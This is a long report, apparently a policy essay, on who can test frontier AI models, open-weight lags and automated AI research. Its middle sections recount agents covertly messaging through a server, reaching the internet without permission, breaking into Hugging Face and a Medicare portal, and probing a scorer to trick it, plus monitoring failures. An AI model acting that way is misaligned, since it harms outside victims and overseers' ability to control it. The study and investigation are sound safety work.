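The Commission got its result on Mythos by negotiating. Its spokesperson credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", and Bloomberg reported lobbying but mentioned no formal demand under the Act. The talks started before the Commission could enforce the rules and succeeded less than six weeks after it gained that power. The new powers may have put pressure on Anthropic, but the US had also eased its restrictions by then, so the timing does not show which mattered more.

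At a meeting on 1 December, EU digital ministers called for international cooperation on AI safety, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Hungary had proposed that the law require leading laboratories to host independent evaluators. Anthropic had just announced that unreleased Claude models had solved some of the equations behind two encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Months after ENISA began its tests, companies could still make important security discoveries with models that Europe had no chance to examine.

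### What decided who could test

Compute does not explain why Britain could test Mythos in April and the EU could not. Testers used the model remotely, so they did not need enough chips to run it. In the large comparison of agents described earlier, the average attempt used 115,000 tokens. Mythos 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens and no more than that for input, so 1,000 attempts of that length would cost at most $4,600. Hacking tests can run much longer, but even a hundred times as many tokens would cost at most $460,000, which a national agency could afford.

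Anthropic may have had too little compute to serve more organisations, as the White House suggested when it opposed the first expansion. Even then, someone would still have to decide which organisations got access first.

The Decoder emphasises technical staff. The British institute has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical employees, and it can pay more than standard government rates. By April 2026 it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before public launch. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to recruit experts and fill senior posts the previous autumn. Britain's technical staff are a good explanation for its early start, because a company is more likely to share an unreleased model with people who can test it well and report its faults usefully.

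But expertise did not guarantee access. AISI tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, reportedly did not receive Mythos 5.1, and was testing again before the release of 5.2. Its staff cannot have changed enough in a few months to explain the gap. The US case also weakens the argument, since CAISI had much less money than AISI and lost its leaders, yet other parts of the US government used the model.

Diplomatic ties seem to have helped Britain in July, when it could test Mythos 5 but the EU could not. Despite those ties, Britain's AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg does not say whether Anthropic or the White House withheld it, which matters for judging how much power the company had.

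Permission from Anthropic and the US government best explains which governments could test Mythos. Anthropic chose the first partners and made the offer to ENISA, and the US government could overrule the company, as it did on 12 June. Britain's skilled staff made it a more attractive partner, but neither expertise nor European law gave a foreign government a way to test Mythos without the consent of both. Anthropic also needed computing power to build a model worth restricting, but this affected governments' access less directly.

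### What five months meant for defence

European organisations benefited from some of the repairs that Anthropic's partners made, because customers everywhere can install the update when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw in widely used software. By May, Anthropic and its first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. ENISA's absence mattered more for software that those partners had no reason to examine, such as a European water company's systems.

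Access could have saved a lot of work on such systems. The consulting firm Booz Allen reported that one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team months. Some participants in Anthropic's early programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, a period when ENISA had no access. These are the organisations' own figures, and Anthropic did not publish how severe the flaws were or how many had been fixed.

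Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy, but 45% of surveyed IT providers take months to patch* (2026) describes an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. If a developer took a month to repair a flaw and a provider took three more months to apply the patch, the provider would be exposed until mid-August if testers found the flaw in mid-April, and until mid-January if they found it in mid-September.

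ENISA's wider assessment of cybersecurity in the EU also suggests that earlier access would have helped less than one might expect from the number of flaws discovered. ENISA expects reports of flaws to arrive faster than many organisations can check and repair them. Finding more flaws in April would have added to the backlog of checks and repairs unless European agencies had also hired people to deal with it. The delay therefore did the most harm to organisations that had staff ready to make repairs but did not know where their systems were weakest.

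Attackers may also have caught up during the wait. Open-weight models lag by four months on average, less than the five months between Mythos Preview's announcement and ENISA's first confirmed tests. That average is for general ability, and a model can lag further behind in hacking. ENISA rated the cyber threat "substantial" throughout the two years to July 2026, but it had not yet factored in the effect of AI, so we can't tell from the rating whether the delay caused harm.

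CERT-In ran only small experiments with Mythos because it did not want to send sensitive government data to servers it did not control. American agencies can use Mythos 5.2 on a cloud built for such data. To scan its most important systems, a foreign agency in CERT-In's position would need permission to use the model, computing power it trusts, and Anthropic's agreement to run Mythos there.

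## Who first noticed the OpenAI agent break-ins of summer 2026

When some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and datasets, Hugging Face noticed first. OpenAI took another week to work out that its agents were responsible, although some of its staff had seen related behaviour in May. OpenAI had the chips and records to examine its own agents, and did not need anyone's permission to do so.

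| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI's agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about a test | On-call staff at OpenAI, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server | OpenAI's security responders |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 13 July |
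| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | The public, in detail |

### Two companies with half the evidence each

In July OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet.

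Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security records for unusual activity, and SecurityBrief UK reports that this system flagged the intrusion. Dubach, drawing on Hugging Face's timeline, writes that the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. AI tools then helped its staff reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

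The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about agents inside OpenAI's own research systems. At first, nobody at OpenAI saw a connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

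OpenAI had records of who carried out the attack and Hugging Face had records of what the attacker did, so neither could explain the whole event until they shared what they had. OpenAI was also somewhat lucky, because the activity that set off the alert had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to follow up the server name.

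### Eight weeks of warnings

The agents left their first message for one another on an OpenAI server on 12 May. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using this improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. This was more than six weeks before the break-in and about eight weeks before OpenAI realised its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

On 27 June staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run. They saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

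A week later the agents' heavy activity crashed the server. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, built a replacement and told the software's maker about a flaw they had found. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Other staff had known about the board for at least a week. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

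Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees. It wrote in a technical report on 26 August that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day that they "should have".

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of records of its models at work and found more warning signs. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply.

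The test contributed to the problem because agents with impossible tasks kept looking for other ways to pass. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI checked its past results during the investigation and found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

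These signs are easier to interpret in hindsight. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, and agents often cheat on tests in harmless ways, such as by looking up an answer. Hugging Face also had an easier detection problem, because an intruder in a company's live systems is always a reason for alarm, whereas OpenAI expected to see hacking in a hacking test. These difficulties may explain why the team in May did not foresee an attack on another company. They are a weaker excuse for letting the test continue on 27 June, when staff already knew that agents were communicating through a server meant for something else.

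### Having records and reading them

OpenAI already had software that could have read the agents' records. These monitors check the reasoning that models write down as they work and flag suspicious passages. Before July, they covered many of OpenAI's largest training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, because the company had improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after learning what had happened. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the alert of 27 June did not lead anyone to stop the test. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is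 false.

Computing power still matters here, since a monitor has to process a large share of what the agents write, and OpenAI says it is putting significantly more compute into this work. But the amounts are small for a company of its size. METR estimates that the outside investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services to analyse the attack. OpenAI was projected to spend that much on R&D compute about every 23 minutes in 2025. The company could afford to monitor these tests but had chosen to monitor other work, so attention was scarcer than compute in this case.

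### The Australian Medicare portal

Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems without OpenAI's help, but the Australian government heard about its breach from OpenAI. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in August and informed the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

In this case OpenAI, which held the records, knew about the incident somewhere between ten and forty days before the government, the victim, did. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to establish what its agents had done. But until the government heard of the incident, it could not check its systems for damage, warn anyone affected or question OpenAI. How soon it found out depended on how soon OpenAI read its records and then decided to tell it.

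The delay may also have mattered to others. The agents accessed the portal more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed this in June, it would have had another reason to take the alert of 27 June seriously.

### What British testers found in four days

Britain's AISI found similar behaviour soon after the Hugging Face attack, in the July tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol described earlier. Those tests show how quickly an outside body can notice a problem when it runs the models itself.

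Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper, which covers 122 attempts at two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July. Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of the attempts, about 8%. None of these actions succeeded, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

On 28 July AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. It began an investigation within an hour, and the law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI ended the tests. The institute published its findings on 4 August, ten days after its first test run.

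AISI had far fewer runs to watch than OpenAI did, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the company. AISI was also surprised by how severe the behaviour was, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. It had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. It started these runs four days after OpenAI publicly linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, so it had some reason to expect trouble.

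Still, 122 attempts were enough to reveal a serious problem in models from two companies. OpenAI could not have learned from its own logs that Anthropic's model behaved this way too. AISI could compare the models because both companies gave it access, and it could investigate immediately because the records were its own. Its access was less assured because, as Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* points out, it depended on voluntary agreements with the developers.

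### What investigators could check

Outsiders needed OpenAI's records to explain the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face's logs showed what the agents had done to its systems, but not why they had done it or how they had organised themselves. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to find out.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. METR disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI emphasised the agents' attempts to find solutions to their tasks online, while METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them. If OpenAI had kept the records to itself, the public would have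 had only the company's interpretation.

But OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events from 7 to 13 July. METR says the agreed period was 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the records it saw date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training and how OpenAI handled its own investigation. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims. The dates on which OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs therefore rest on the company's own account.

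The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit, the company gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some they already had. They revised their report substantially after each return visit, which shows how much their conclusions depended on what OpenAI supplied.

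They tested whether their final set of transcripts was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agents that had sent them. From this they estimated that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. They could not fully rule out that agents had altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July.

The three investigators also depended on an OpenAI model for much of their analysis. They had six days to study more than a thousand very long transcripts, too little time to read them all, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol with free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. It made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

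OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. But METR acknowledges that its wish to keep companies willing to invite investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation conducted under such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access comparable to that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and suggested that the law might have to require this for severe incidents.

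METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack because the company had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. Their agreement also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

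## Whether open-weight models and publication close the gap

OpenAI could keep outside investigators from running its research model, but a developer loses this control over an open-weight model once other people have downloaded its parameters. Open models take months to catch up with closed ones, however, and parameters are only part of what an outsider needs. If open models caught up within weeks, outsiders could study almost everything the leading companies know about, and unequal compute would matter much less for foresight.

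### Why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a model that could classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy. In 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, trace such falls to two causes: chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations. Their model combines the two:

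p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance p. Both functions improve over time.

When a given level of performance gets cheaper, more developers can reach it, which is called the *access effect*. A given budget also buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead too, which is called the *performance effect*. A university can eventually afford to train a model that only a large company could train before, but by then the company has trained a better one.

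Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous abilities, such as exploiting flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons, will most likely appear first in the models of the largest investors and then spread. Society has to prepare between their first appearance and their spread. The researchers therefore want large developers to test for such abilities and governments to set up ways to share the results.

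Leaders lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute can barely improve them. Some harms also require only a certain level of performance. Once a small developer's model can find a flaw in a hospital's software, a better model elsewhere protects the hospital only if someone uses it for defence. Pilz and colleagues think such defence could work in cybersecurity but doubt that it would in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence.

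In other ways the real gap may be wider than the simple model implies. Large investors have increased their spending faster than everyone else, and they keep some of their algorithms secret.

### What a tenth of the compute implies

The curves in the paper are conceptual, so they do not give a lag in months. A rough calculation can. Suppose two developers use equally good methods, but the leader has R times as much compute. If efficiency multiplies by g each year, the smaller developer matches the leader's current model after this many months:

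lag = 12 × log(R) ÷ log(g)

With a tenth of the leader's compute, the smaller developer is 25 months behind if efficiency triples each year, 15 months behind if it grows sixfold, and 7 months behind if it grows sixtyfold. If the leader discovered a dangerous ability in January 2026, the smaller developer would reach it in February 2028, April 2027 or August 2026, respectively.

These figures assume that the smaller developer's budget never grows. If efficiency triples and both developers quadruple their compute each year, the smaller one's effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The lag then falls to 11 months, even though the leader still has ten times as much compute.

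| Yearly gain from efficiency and extra compute | Lag if the leader has 10 times the compute | 16 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 30 months | 75 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 19 months | 46 months |
| 12-fold | 11 months | 13 months | 33 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 8 months | 20 months |

The last column is closer to a university's position. A university relying on efficiency gains alone would be more than six years behind at the slowest rate.

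### How far behind open-weight models are

Measured lags are much shorter. Epoch AI's four-month average comes from its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted the closed model as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the test data.

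That rule favors open models. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. In an earlier Epoch AI analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months.

The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and sets score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold, it counts the months between the first closed model to cross it and the first open one. The lag was about four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot download.

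Developers of open models may have trained on public test questions or very similar tasks. If so, the figure from private tests is the better guide to what the models can do, though it may be somewhat too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to protect private questions, and faulty hosting can lower the scores. The researchers also relied heavily on Claude Opus 4.7's judgements to select comparable results, though they overruled some of them.

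Other comparisons use a single index or kind of skill. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 achieved it. By then, the best closed model had moved further ahead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a seven-month lag on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

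Government assessments of the gap have concentrated on hacking. NDTV reports that Britain's AISI put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A joint US and British assessment put Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot, about six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Many published figures compare countries rather than open and closed models. China makes most of the best open-weight models, but its companies also sell closed ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models of both kinds had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

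| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, many tests, not significantly worse | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | The same, but with a higher score required | 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Open and closed, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, in NDTV | Chinese open and closed frontier, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
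| Epoch AI | Chinese and American, many tests | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |

All of these comparisons start when a closed model comes out, so they leave out the insider lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds its writer's own estimate of two months for models that American companies hold back.

### Why the lag is shorter than the calculation

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. By the formula, a developer with that much less compute should have been 27 months behind at the 3-fold rate, or 12 months at the 12-fold rate.

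In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho examines three ways a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute might make up the difference. It could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of their models.

He doubts that smaller companies invent faster. A shortage of chips pushes them to use compute more efficiently, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has developed important methods for doing so. But larger companies can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, which widens the gap.

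Copying methods is quicker than inventing them because a rival's success shows what is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less compute. But the copier still has to find out what works and then train a model, which may take another three months. The leaders can also copy from smaller rivals, most easily when those rivals publish.

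Ho considers distillation the most promising explanation, because it helps the follower much more than the leader. DeepSeek used outputs of its R1 model to train smaller models. One with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on a mathematics test, where R1 scored 97.3%, but 49.1% on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. From several such comparisons, Ho guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in compute severalfold but does not close it. Companies still have to do their own reinforcement learning to get models that reason well across many kinds of task.

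ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the think tank IFP that is consistent with Ho's conclusion. IFP calculates that American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which should put them 13 months ahead. This lead matches the table's figure for twelvefold yearly gains. IFP estimates that distillation reduces the lead by about 6.5 months. Its evidence is scarce and comes partly from the same experiments with R1, so the estimate is not an independent check on Ho's conclusion.

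Companies dispute how much of this copying happens and how much it achieves. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described a report in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Moonshot, one of the three, later attributed the gains in Kimi K3 to a new architecture. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the effect of the reported campaigns as very mixed.

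The real gap in compute may also be smaller than the official one. The White House claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Companies can also rent chips abroad legally, although that became harder in November 2026.

### New limits in November 2026

On 19 November the United States began requiring licences for some overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report, puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, that many would need over seven months for a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's. Operators that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

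Unnamed sources told Reuters that the Chinese company Z.ai had missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of defences against distillation. They said the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot, which prefers to rent chips abroad, reportedly expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all overseas access. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the defences would affect updates to existing models sooner, while the limits on computing power would mainly affect the large training runs for new flagship models.

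Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for customers who seem to be collecting training data. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that Anthropic claims its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but warns that this may not last. Companies cannot easily hide everything, because when a customer uses Claude for programming, many of the actions run on the customer's own computer, where the customer can record them and train another model on them.

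Around the same time, press reports began to put the lag at six to nine months. Some measurement supports the lower part of this range. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The outlet projects, without giving a method, that the lag will reach nine months if the defences against distillation work. Its projection starts from an estimate of three to six months that Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, made in September. In June, well before the new rule, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had already spoken of a lead of six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

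Artificial Analysis's index seems to show a much larger change, with the gap growing from 3 points to 18. This growth reflects both new models and a new scale, because Artificial Analysis revised its tests between the two comparisons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives GLM-5.3 a score of 60 and Claude Opus 5 a score of 63. In Tom's Hardware's later figures, the leading Chinese model has 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2 has 65.

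A reported delay to an open model doesn't affect the lag measured in the LessWrong post until the model is released, because the post's method records a gap only when an open model closes it. Epoch AI's daily method reflects the delay sooner, because the lag grows by a day for every day without a better open model. For late 2026, six to seven months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the general lag, and nine months is a plausible forecast. Both figures could be too low for tasks that resemble the private benchmarks.

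### What outsiders can learn from open weights

Outsiders can examine an open-weight model's internal features, retrain it, and repeat experiments for as long as they have the chips. This *white-box access* has helped academics discover risks that developers had not reported. It also allows tougher tests of dangerous skills, because a tester can train the model not to refuse harmful requests, as an attacker might, and then measure what it can do.

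When an open-weight model gains an ability, another developer has usually seen it already. Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023, and the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. A developer that relies on distilling other companies' models is especially unlikely to reach a new ability first. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned his staff from doing this because he thought that copying Claude would help the company narrow the gap but make it hard to overtake its rivals.

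Open weights are therefore better for understanding a known ability than for warning that a new one is coming. They can still give early warning that an ability will spread widely. A hospital may be safe while only a few vetted firms have a hacking model, but in much greater danger once anyone can download one. Researchers who track open models can estimate when that will happen if they know what the closed models can do.

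Running the largest open models also takes money. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 38 H100 GPUs, far more GPUs than most academics have. Many groups will have to study smaller models or rent a cluster.

### Publishing more than weights

Parameters do not show how a developer made a model. Someone who wants to know where a dangerous ability came from, or whether an earlier version showed signs of it, also needs the training data, the code and copies saved during training. Few developers release all of these.

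In 2023 EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of 16 models built for research, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. It also released the training data and 154 copies of each model saved during training. Models of different sizes were trained on the data in the same order, so researchers can compare them at the same point in training. EleutherAI's researchers used Pythia to test whether they could predict which passages a large model would memorise, a concern when training data contains private information. Predictions based on small models missed many of those passages. Early copies of the large model gave better predictions, but if a model is closed, only its owner would have such copies.

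The Allen Institute for AI does something similar with OLMo, whose training data, code and saved copies are public. Users can search the data for passages that match the model's answers. According to Epoch AI, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training text. Fully open projects like these can show how abilities develop, but their models have tens of billions of parameters at most, far fewer than the leading open-weight models, so a danger that appears only at the largest scale would not show up in them.

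Many open-weight developers share far less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose falling average the first section described, scores companies on 100 questions about topics such as training data, compute, risks and use. In 2025 IBM got 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released open weights but disclosed little about how they built their models. The index's creators changed the questions that year, so the fall in the average is not entirely due to companies becoming more secretive.

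Published methods help competitors repeat an advance and help forecasters decide which trend to extrapolate. Published test results help people who will never train a model. When Anthropic published its test results for Mythos in April 2026, banks and governments could start to prepare without the model's weights. Test results are more useful than weights for early warning because they can come out before the model does. But the developer chooses which results to publish, and outsiders cannot check them until they get access to the model.

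### Openness that depends on large companies

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that releasing a model does little to spread power. Open models can be transparent, and others can reuse and extend them. But a few companies still control the computing power, much of the data and some of the main software tools needed to build and run them at scale. Those companies also benefit when outsiders improve their tools for free, and they can cite openness to argue against regulation.

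The fully open projects partly support this. EleutherAI relies on donated cloud services. CNAS (2026) notes that the Allen Institute used distillation to develop Olmo 3, so even a model with public data depended partly on stronger models. Moonshot rents American chips, so its next release depends on a US licensing rule.

Defenders of open models can reasonably reply that, for models already released, outsiders do not need to control the whole supply chain to learn about a risk. A university that has downloaded a model can finish its study whatever the developer decides, while researchers who relied on OpenAI's fine-tuning service are losing access to it. The reply is much weaker for the next generation of models, because nobody can make a company release its parameters. Meta, once the most prominent supporter of open weights, launched Muse Spark as a closed model in 2026, and Epoch AI sees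 signs that Alibaba is also moving towards closed releases.

Widder, Whittaker and West are therefore more persuasive about the companies' power than about what outsiders can learn. Open weights let outsiders discover things the developer missed, but the companies still decide how recent the released models are.

### The danger of releasing weights

A developer that releases a model's parameters cannot take them back. If a company finds that customers are misusing a hosted model, it can close their accounts or add safeguards. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that distillation can have a similar effect, because someone who copies a model this way may reproduce its abilities without its safety measures. The Forum is an industry body funded by large developers, which would also benefit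 from less copying.

Openness also shortens the time to prepare, which Pilz and colleagues consider very important. If open models took two years to match Mythos at hacking, software companies could repair most of the flaws Mythos found before then. A six-month lag would leave much less time, especially for organisations that are slow to apply patches. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a Z.ai cofounder predicted in June 2026 that China would have a Mythos-level model by the end of the year.

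In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues reply to such worries by arguing that critics should measure the *marginal risk* of a release, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. If instructions for a crime are already easy to find, an open model that repeats them adds little danger. Much of the research they reviewed had not measured marginal risk.

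The strength of that reply depends on what else is available to attackers. It was strong for many 2023 models but is weaker for an open model that matches Mythos, which Anthropic restricts because ordinary attackers have nothing as good. But an open equivalent would also help defenders. India's CERT-In, which was reluctant to send sensitive data to outside servers, could run an open model on its own machines.

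Developers can reduce the conflict by delaying the release of the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A delay gives defenders time to make repairs, particularly if the developer publishes its test results and lets selected outsiders use the model in the meantime. But independent researchers wait longer for white-box access, and until the release the developer decides who gets access to the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

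## Whether AI research inside the laboratories turns early knowledge into power

Outsiders can study the models that companies release, but companies also use their newest models to develop the next ones. If a model speeds up AI research, it may give its developer a longer lead as well as early warning. The developer also owns or rents the compute that the research needs, and keeps most of the records of how fast the work is going.

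### What companies count as automated research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

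By this measure, Claude led under 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no work at AL5, where a system would identify a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which it rated with its own models. If those models overrate AI's contribution, the share would be too high. That error would distort the share itself more than its rise since February, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way.

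The share of work Claude does also differs from how much it speeds up research. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude finished its part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from the work that people and Claude do together. According to The Decoder, human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

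OpenAI defines the "automated research intern" it announced in the same month as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that even among four-to-eight-hour tasks, more than half of those OpenAI's agents completed had needed a person to step in.

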